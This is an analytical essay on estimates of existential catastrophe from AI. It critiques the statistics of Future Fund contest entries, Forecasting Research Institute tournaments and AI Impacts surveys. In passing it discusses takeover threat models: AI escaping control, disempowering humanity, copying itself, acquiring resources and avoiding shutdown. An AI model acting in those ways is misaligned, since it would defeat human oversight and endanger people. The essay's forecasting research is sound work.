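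The fund's conditional question asked about AGI by 2070, but the fund gave no probability for AGI by that date. Beckstead did say that the yearly chance of AGI in his distribution fell over the century to about half its starting level. If the fall is steady and the total by 2100 is 60%, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2043, which matches his figure, and about 41% by 2070. Multiplying 41% by the 15% chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 gives a chance of about 6% that AGI arrives by then and leads to catastrophe.

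The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises gave AGI almost the same chances of arriving by 2070 and 2100, but put the conditional risk at only 6%. If the fund had adopted that figure, its estimate of the risk would have fallen below its 7% threshold, even with no change in its view of when AGI would arrive.

### What happened to the contest

Entries were due by 23 December, but FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes and two of the same questions: the probability of AGI by 2043, and the probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070. It drew 135 submissions (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Alex Bates won one of the two $25,000 third prizes for "Dissolving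 AI Risk", first written for the Future Fund. The judges said they didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### An estimate of 1.6%

Bates, whose background is in health economics, kept most of Carlsmith's structure but dropped the timing premise, because the fund's question assumes AGI. In its place, Bates added the chance that nobody deliberately sets the AI to do something catastrophic. Forty-two readers of websites where people discuss AI risk gave a probability for each of the six factors. The averages ranged from 57% for AI going on to disempower humanity to 97% for strong incentives to build it, and their product is 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, the same people gave an average of 23.2%. Both figures are close to the fund's 15%, if a little higher.

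Bates then replaced each average with the full spread of answers, a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the search for alien civilisations. For each of the six questions separately, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers to get the risk in one simulated world, and repeated the process 5,000 times. Just over half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

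The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies all n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Bates explained the drop from 18.7% by noting that low answers change a product more than high ones do. An answer of 10% cuts the running product to a tenth of its value, and no later answer can raise it again, because no probability exceeds 1.

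### Which average to use

As a smaller example, suppose catastrophe requires two events, and each has a probability that is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. If the two are independent, there are nine equally likely products.

| | Second factor 10% | Second factor 50% | Second factor 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factor 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| First factor 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| First factor 90% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

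Someone who ignored the uncertainty and used 50% for both factors would get 25%. The mean of the nine products is also 25%, but their median is 9%, their geometric mean is 12.7%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 15.6%.

Suppose an insurer promises to pay $100 if the catastrophe happens. Its expected payout, averaged over the nine cases, is $25. If it charges the median, $9, the premium covers the expected payout in five of the nine cases, but the insurer loses an average of $16 per policy because the expected payouts in the other four are much higher. In general, if a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the expected loss is L times the mean probability, so a decision based on expected loss requires the mean.

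The mean was also the right figure for the contest, since Beckstead had defined the fund's probabilities as fair betting odds. The mean of the 5,000 simulated products was 9.65%, between the fund's 15% and its lower threshold of 7%. Persuading the fund to adopt 9.65% would have won neither of the large prizes, while the essay's 1.6% was low enough for the $1.5 million prize. Critics raised this objection soon after the essay appeared. Bates answered that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, and that the distribution mattered more than any single number.

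Some evidence supports that default. When several people forecast the same event, the geometric mean of their odds has often been more accurate than the mean or median of their probabilities. But nobody actually forecast the simulated products. If the aim is to pool the views of 42 people, the natural inputs are their 42 totals, and pooling their direct answers in this way gave 23.2%.

Multiplying each person's own six answers and pooling those products, again by the geometric mean of odds, gives 2.3%. The like-for-like comparison is between this figure and 23.2%, whereas Bates had compared 18.7% with 23.2% and taken their closeness as a sign that respondents were consistent. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain part of the tenfold gap between 2.3% and 23.2%. A few extreme respondents could also produce much of it, because a geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny values. In the simulation,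 dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Does ignorance make the world safer?

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* examines whether spreading out the inputs lowers the risk, which would paradoxically mean that people could make themselves safer by becoming less sure of everything. It models Carlsmith's premises in Analytica, a program for drawing and running probabilistic models. Starting from his original 5%, widening the uncertainty around all six premises together lowers the median to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean. The mean falls slightly only because the model holds each premise's median fixed as its distribution widens. If the means are held fixed instead, the mean of the product doesn't change.

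The effect also reverses if the argument lists the steps to safety instead of the steps to disaster. Suppose humanity survives only if two things go right, each with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90% as before. The mean chance of survival is 25% and the median is 9%, so the mean risk is 75% and the median risk is 91%. Uncertainty now seems to raise the risk. Someone who reports medians can therefore make uncertainty seem to lower or raise the risk by choosing which steps to list.

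The method worked for alien civilisations because it was used to answer a different question. Multiplying plausible guesses gives a large number of civilisations in the galaxy, yet astronomers have seen none. Suppose there are equally likely to be ten billion civilisations or none besides ours. The expected number is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so seeing nobody is not very surprising. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted the probability that the number is below one, which depends on the whole distribution. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that the relevant quantity for catastrophe is the mean.

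The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Bates wanted funders to put more effort into learning whether the real risk is high or low, because the two cases call for different policies. For example, if a quarter of the houses on a street will burn down, an inspection is pointless when every house carries the same 25% risk, but well worth paying for when half of them have faulty wiring and a 50% risk while the others are safe.

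We can't tell from the survey which of these cases AI resembles. A respondent who answers 50% may think the outcome depends on luck, or that it is almost settled by some fact about alignment that research could uncover. But the answers do suggest that the chance of AI going on to disempower humanity is the factor to examine first. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put it at 76%, against 57% for the whole group. Using the experts' figure for that one factor raises the group's product from 18.7% to 24.9%, more than halfway to the experts' 29.6%.

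### Are the factors independent?

Even with the mean, the simulation is flawed because it assumes that a forecaster's high answer on one factor doesn't make high answers on the others more likely. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six factors 10% and another gives each of them 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from one forecaster or the other, the mean total is 0.545⁶, or 2.6%.

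Only two of the 64 combinations match what either person believes. The other 62 combine one person's answers for some steps with the other's answers for the rest, even though each answer was supposed to assume that the earlier steps had already happened.

A reader suggested checking the simulation by multiplying each respondent's own answers together. The mean of those products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% in the simulation. Almost all of the difference comes from covariance between the answers, which the simulation removed by shuffling them across respondents. Bates had found mostly small correlations between pairs of questions, but six factors make 15 pairs, and small correlations across many pairs can add up.

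Bates accepted that the shuffling might have lowered the result by about half, and thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That might be fair if the question is whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%. But the error was too large for the contest, where the fund's own estimate was 15%. The survey gives 17.3% when each person's answers are kept together and the results are averaged as betting odds require, so the fund had no reason to lower its estimate because of it.

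Shuffling answers between people would remove an error if some people are simply gloomy and give high answers to everything, whether or not the steps are connected. But if their pessimism comes from a single belief, such as that institutions are incompetent, the factors really are correlated. Engineers who model nuclear reactors have the same difficulty when one uncertain quantity affects several components.

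The Analytica model also draws each factor independently, which makes high totals rarer. Using the spread of answers from Carlsmith's reviewers, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* estimates about a 5% chance that an expert would put the total above 27%. But three of the twelve reviewers gave totals of 30% or more. They were pessimistic about most of the premises at once, which rarely happens when the model draws each answer separately.

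### A network with a moving end date

Another entry, *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (Pilditch, 2022), models how the factors depend on one another. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which propositions depend on which, together with a table of conditional probabilities for each proposition. Assuming that AGI has been built, the network gives a 5.32% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and 11.22% by 2100, with large standard deviations of 3.42 and 6.86 percentage points.

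The network can represent a cause that affects several steps. For example, the people deploying an AI may not understand the system they are putting it into, such as a power grid or a market. If they don't, the AI has an 80% chance of having misaligned goals and an 80% chance of being able to escape control. If they do, both chances are 60%. Pilditch put the probability that they don't understand the system in 2070 at 40%, so the chance of both problems together is 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6², or 47.2%. Treating the two problems as independent would give 46.2%, so the shared cause makes very little difference with these numbers.

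The result depends far more on one input, Pilditch's assumed 20% chance that by 2070 the surrounding systems would give an AI enough levers to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying this by 47.2% gives 9.4%. The network roughly halves that, mainly because developers who can see the danger have little incentive to build or deploy the AI. Working through the tables with the central inputs gives 4.9%, close to the simulated figure, and doubling the 20% would roughly double the answer. Pilditch, a specialist in modelling and not in AI, recommended more research on the 20% figure.

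The end date would have decided whether this estimate crossed a prize threshold, since the 2070 figure is below 7% and the 2100 figure is well above it. Neither figure fully answers the fund's question, which put a deadline on AGI but none on the catastrophe. A full answer would include catastrophes after 2100, and the curve is still rising in 2100.

The rise is harder to interpret. Given that AGI exists, the inputs for whether people can design and afford it no longer matter. The increase between 2070 and 2100 comes from three other inputs that Pilditch assumed would grow steadily: how hard it is to see what an AI can do, how poorly people understand the systems they put it into, and how vulnerable those systems are. The model also calculates each year without carrying anything over from the year before.

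Pilditch treats the result as cumulative risk, meaning that an AGI that exists by 2070 has a 5.32% chance of having caused a catastrophe by then, and the chance grows to 11.22% over the next 30 years because of the lag. But the same calculation could also describe an AGI first built in 2100, in a more opaque and vulnerable world, in which case arriving 30 years later roughly doubles the danger.

These readings have very different implications for whether to delay AGI, and the model gives no way to choose between them because it has no variable for when AGI arrived. It assigns the same risk by 2070 to an AGI finished in late 2069 and to one that has been running since 2040, although the first would have had almost no time to do harm. Pilditch acknowledges the problem in a footnote and suggests that a version of the network with links between years could fix it.

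### Dividing the risk among routes

All of these models multiply the probabilities of the steps along one route to catastrophe. An entry by Dibbu instead started from the total risk of catastrophe after AGI and divided it among kinds of catastrophe, including misaligned AGI. Dibbu capped the total risk at 70%, then halved the cap to 35% to leave room for kinds nobody has thought of. Dibbu estimated the expected number of other kinds at least as likely as misaligned AGI to be 5.8. Misaligned AGI can therefore account for at most 1/6.8 of the 35%, or about 5%.

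This argument works only if the catastrophes exclude one another, so that their probabilities add up to no more than 35%. If several could happen in the same future, each could have a high probability. The argument also depends mostly on the claim that so many other dangers are at least as likely as misaligned AGI, which someone worried about AI would reject.

Even if both assumptions are accepted, dividing by the expected number of catastrophes is a mistake. Suppose there is a 58% chance that ten other catastrophes are at least as likely as misaligned AGI, and a 42% chance that none is. The expected number is still 5.8. The cap on misaligned AGI is 35%/11, or 3.2%, in the first case and the full 35% in the second. The weighted average is 16.5%, more than three times Dibbu's figure and slightly above the fund's original 15%.

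## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. Many of them later estimated both the probability that AGI would arrive and the risk of extinction if it did, so the two estimates can be compared.

### Stages and incentives

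The tournament had four stages. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, which wrote up the main arguments on each side. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

It is hard to reward accurate forecasts about 2100 when nobody will know the answers until then, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that ran past 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others best scored highest, and they also tended to be less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, both far below their groups' medians. But superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, and they are a small community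 whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

The experts were not representative of their fields. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. According to the full report, as quoted in those comments, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists.

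### Risk and arrival side by side

The table gives median forecasts. Extinction includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
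| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

The arrival question relied on the judgment of Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, and only five AI experts answered it. Participants also forecast when a single system would pass four tests of ability, including a two-hour Turing test with determined questioners. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among the nine AI experts who answered.

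The two groups gave similar probabilities that AGI would arrive by 2100 but very different probabilities that AI would cause extinction by then. If AI could cause extinction only after Bostrom had affirmed AGI, dividing each group's extinction probability by its arrival probability would give conditional risks of about 0.5% and 3.4%. Most of the eightfold gap in extinction forecasts would then reflect disagreement about how dangerous AGI is. But the experts also expected AGI earlier, which leaves more years before 2100 for something to go wrong, and the division attributes the risk from those extra years to AGI being more dangerous.

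Estimates this small also depend on how the question is worded. According to a comment under the announcement, when the organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants. Nobody had tested that, so ratios between very small forecasts deserve some caution.

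### What "more than quadrupled" refers to

The tournament had no question about the risk of extinction if AGI arrives. The organisers asked one in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, without team discussion or rewards for accuracy. According to Hadshar's summary, superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecast of AI extinction by 2100 if AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070. Other accounts put this conditional forecast at about 1%, which is only 2.6 times the tournament's 0.38%.

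Both descriptions refer to the same answer. The 78 superforecasters who completed the survey had a median of 0.225% in the tournament, lower than the whole group's. Their median in the survey was 1%, 4.4 times as high. This is the better comparison because both numbers come from the same people. The arrival figures in the next table come from Hadshar's companion post on the survey's timing questions.

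| Forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, from the tournament | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

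The survey defined AGI much as the Future Fund had, as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. It defined transformative AI by economic growth, requiring world output in some year to exceed the previous record by more than 15%.

Even the fourfold increase may be partly an effect of wording. The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction. The survey asked for the probability of human extinction assuming AGI by 2070, without mentioning a cause. Someone who took that literally would have included nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. In the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, so on a literal reading, assuming AGI did not change the estimate. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, since the question was about AGI, but the data can't show how many.

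### Do the figures fit together?

Taking the survey answers as forecasts of AI extinction, the formula for total risk gives this for the superforecasters, with r as the risk when AGI has not arrived by 2070:

0.225% = 13% × 1% + 87% × r

The first product is 0.13%, which leaves 0.095% for worlds without AGI by 2070, so r is about 0.11%. This is plausible for a figure that covers both AGI arriving between 2070 and 2100 and catastrophes from weaker systems. It is about a ninth of the risk with AGI by 2070. For the AI experts, the first product accounts for 1.2 percentage points of their 2% total, and r is 1%. Both sets of medians pass the consistency check, although individuals could still have given inconsistent answers.

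The check is easy to pass, because it fails only if the first product exceeds the total. With a 1% conditional risk, that would take an arrival probability above 22.5%. The arrival probability can't be taken from the Bostrom question, which concerns a different kind of AGI and was answered by a different set of people. A straight line between that question's figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% by 2070, and 42% of 1% is 0.42%, which would falsely appear to contradict the total of 0.225%. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's premises also gave AGI a much higher chance by 2070, 40%, so their dates can't be combined with this group's risk either.

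The answers to the growth questions are inconsistent. The survey also asked whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% by 2100, which is its definition of transformative AI with the deadline moved from 2070. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. Yet the superforecasters' median fell from 3.8% to 3%, and the AI experts' fell from 15% to 5%, a threefold difference between two wordings of the same milestone. Some people must have answered inconsistently or read the two questions differently. The words "transformative AI" may have made them think of powerful AI in general, whatever its effect on growth.

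The choice of milestone also affects how much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. With AGI as the milestone, the experts' arrival probability was 1.5 times the superforecasters' and their conditional risk was six times as high. With transformative AI, the ratios were 3.9 and 3, so the two groups differed more on timing than on danger. Superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was more than three times as likely as explosive growth, while the experts thought the two were almost equally likely. Doubts about whether AGI would transform the economy therefore count as doubts about arrival when the milestone is transformative AI, but not when it is AGI.

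The gap between the two groups also depends on the time horizon. Given AGI by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts put it at 6% and 7%. The experts' estimate is therefore six times the superforecasters' for 2100 but only a little over twice as high for 2200, because superforecasters placed two thirds of the risk after 2100 and the experts placed only one seventh of it there.

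### Scoring the short-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The percentages below are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
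|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. This result alone favours the experts' forecast by nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to one, but this assumes the results are independent. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains most of each result, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

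This is a good reason to move the superforecasters' arrival dates earlier, but how far is less clear, because the four tests cover only a small part of the work that AGI would have to do under the survey's definition. If the 78 superforecasters had raised their probability of AGI by 2070 from 13% to the AI experts' 20% and kept the conditional risks from the check above, their total risk would have risen from 0.225% to 0.29%. If they had been certain of AGI by 2070, their total would have reached 1%, half the experts' total. So even a very large error about timing can't explain the whole gap.

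The scores provide much less evidence about conditional risk. Someone who thinks AGI would be safe and someone who thinks it would be deadly can both expect an olympiad gold in 2025, in which case the gold is no evidence of who is right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Short-term questions can test a view only if the view implies unusual short-term forecasts.

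Superforecasters may still have given low figures for both arrival and danger because they expect the world to change slowly, in which case a mistake about arrival is some reason to doubt their figures for danger. But the same expectation helped them on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risk.

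### Bringing the two sides together

The tournament changed few minds, which some participants blamed on the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, forgetting the subject in the meantime and having to go back to their notes. Other critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again with a smaller group and more discussion, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended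 some of them.

The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise that person's view and look for questions their disagreement depended on. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

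Both groups forecast the probability of existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among the public and policymakers rather than to the arguments they had heard. At the end, each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side would have put them. Unfamiliarity with those arguments is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, although a few participants still felt misunderstood.

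The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is not a finding, but the study can show which other questions they disagreed about.

### Which questions would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened. The organisers then calculated each question's value of information, a measure of how much a person should expect their estimate of the risk to move when they learn whether the event happened. An event that would move the estimate a lot still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen.

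For the concerned group, the most valuable question about 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. The most valuable question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put AI extinction at 5% or more, which would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1%. Each side would learn most from a change of mind among people it trusted. This is reasonable if those people would change their minds only for good reasons, but the questions don't identify those reasons.

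The sceptics also cared about progress in technology capable of killing everyone, which fits their view that extinction is physically hard to bring about. The concerned group cared more about alignment research and about war between major powers. Several popular topics, including American economic growth up to 2030 and mandatory testing of AI models, had no value for the median person on either side.

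The question that would most reduce the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. Two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, show how the calculation works.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
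|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two people start 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two people's probabilities of a positive finding into a single figure of about 22%. Using that figure, the average gap after 2030 is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than at the start. By the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

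Even this small convergence occurs only because the blended calculation gives some weight to Blake's view that a positive finding is less likely. With Yael's own 31.5% chance of a positive finding, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, as consistency requires. The sides would agree slightly more because Yael would probably become less worried, rather than because both had moved toward each other.

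No question about 2030 could be expected to move the median sceptic far. Under the same limit that applied to Carlsmith's doubling, someone at 0.1% has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if a single question could settle much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

### How much was about when?

Other questions in the project separate arrival from danger more directly. The catastrophe forecasts in this table are for 2100.

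| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| The same, given growth above 15% by 2070 | 0.5% | 26% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% |

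"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, as judged by a panel of economists. The two sides agreed almost exactly on its chance of arriving by 2100. If catastrophe requires such AI, the risk of catastrophe given its arrival is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, and the whole disagreement is about what happens after arrival. The two sides could still have expected it in different decades, since nobody asked them for a full probability distribution over arrival dates.

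The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed so strongly about explosive growth that the highest sceptic's estimate was below the lowest concerned participant's. Assuming that such growth happened would barely narrow their disagreement about risk, leaving a gap of 25.5 percentage points. The sceptics' risk estimate would rise fivefold but still be about a fiftieth of the concerned group's.

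Participants disagreed on whether explosive growth would be a good sign. Ten said it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some thought it would mean that AI had become very powerful, while others thought it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI well enough to profit from it, and had survived the year in question. The second argument may also explain why the AI experts in the earlier survey estimated a lower risk after explosive growth than after AGI.

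The sceptics' dates for powerful AI and for AI displacing humans are much harder to treat as a single arrival date. They expected AI to outthink people in most fields this century, but their median date for it to become the main force in the world was more than three centuries later, and three of the eleven answered "never". They thought a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and companies and governments would be slow to adopt AI. They also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

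The 405-year gap between the two displacement dates reflects different judgments about danger as well as timing. Participants were estimating when AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species, and anyone who expects people to keep control of AI will give a late date or none at all.

The sides also disagreed about what goals powerful AI would have. Sceptics argued that AI could have a vast range of goals and that few of them would require killing everyone. The concerned group thought that almost any goal could lead an AI to kill everyone, because humans might interfere with the goal or be using resources the AI needed. This disagreement is about conditional risk and doesn't depend on when either side expected powerful AI to arrive.

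However, the dispute was partly about how long a catastrophe would take to arrive. One sceptic, under the alias James, said that their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. James expected it to take a long time to build such AI, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time again for it to try to kill everyone. Someone who thinks this way could estimate a low risk by 2100 without thinking the eventual risk is low.

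### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about the next thousand years. They grouped several bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in typical wellbeing to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
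| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.)

Rosenberg and colleagues take the last row to mean that both groups saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, but spread it differently over time. On this question the dispute does seem to be mostly about timing, since the concerned group put nearly all of its risk before 2100 and the sceptics put most of theirs after.

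But this question used both a longer horizon and a broader definition of catastrophe than the original. The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was 4.6 times as high, and extending the horizon to 3023 reduced that to 1.3. Most of the convergence in the ratio therefore came from counting milder disasters. In percentage points, the gap grew from 20 to 27 when milder disasters were included, then fell to 10 with the longer horizon, so all of the convergence came from the horizon.

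The sceptics' 7.6% before 2100 was mostly for outcomes that people would survive. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in wellbeing this century, twice the concerned group's figure. Their median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was about 0.02%, compared with about 12% for the concerned group.

Nobody asked for the chance of extinction alone over the thousand years, which is the figure needed to separate the dispute over timing from the dispute over whether extinction will happen at all. If the sceptics had put it at 20%, their low forecast for 2100 would mainly reflect a belief that powerful AI will take a long time to become deadly. If they had put it at 1%, they would be disagreeing about whether AI will ever cause extinction, and a longer forecast period would hardly bring the two sides closer.

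## Surveys that ask experts for both a date and a risk

The tournament and its follow-up had small groups spend many hours on the questions. Surveys reach more people, but each person spends only a few minutes. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked AI experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what risks it would bring. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

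The research group AI Impacts has since asked far more people both questions. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers.

### What AI Impacts asked

The main date question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and say when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each gave three points that paired a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Because 2047 comes from this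 average, it is not the middle respondent's date.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and in their combined forecast it reached 50% in 17 years. The others gave probabilities for fixed years, and in their combined forecast it reached 50% in 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that fitting curves to the answers and combining them both require judgement.

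A separate question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The answers give a risk that is conditional on HLMI and has no time limit. Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction, none of which asked them to assume HLMI.

| Outcome | Assumes HLMI | Deadline | Mean | Median |
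|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction" | Yes | None | 9% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No | None | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | No | None | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | No | 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

These answers are hard to reconcile. If only HLMI could cause such a catastrophe, the risk could not be higher without assuming HLMI than with that assumption, yet the mean answers were 16.2% and 9% respectively. Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, so the difference can't come from asking different people. Some respondents may have feared weaker AI, or thought that disempowerment need not be extremely bad. The format may also have mattered, because respondents divided 100% among five outcomes for one question and gave a single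 number for the other.

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is included in the second. Respondents asked about loss of control still gave a higher mean and median, perhaps because a stated cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two points, which could be chance. Respondents either expected nearly all the risk to fall within a century or paid little attention to the deadline.

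Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the researchers did not become more worried. Their mean answer to the first extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean conditional risk fell from 14% to 9%.

Only 15% of the people contacted took the 2023 survey, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. Worried researchers therefore probably didn't produce the median, though they could still have raised the mean. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned.

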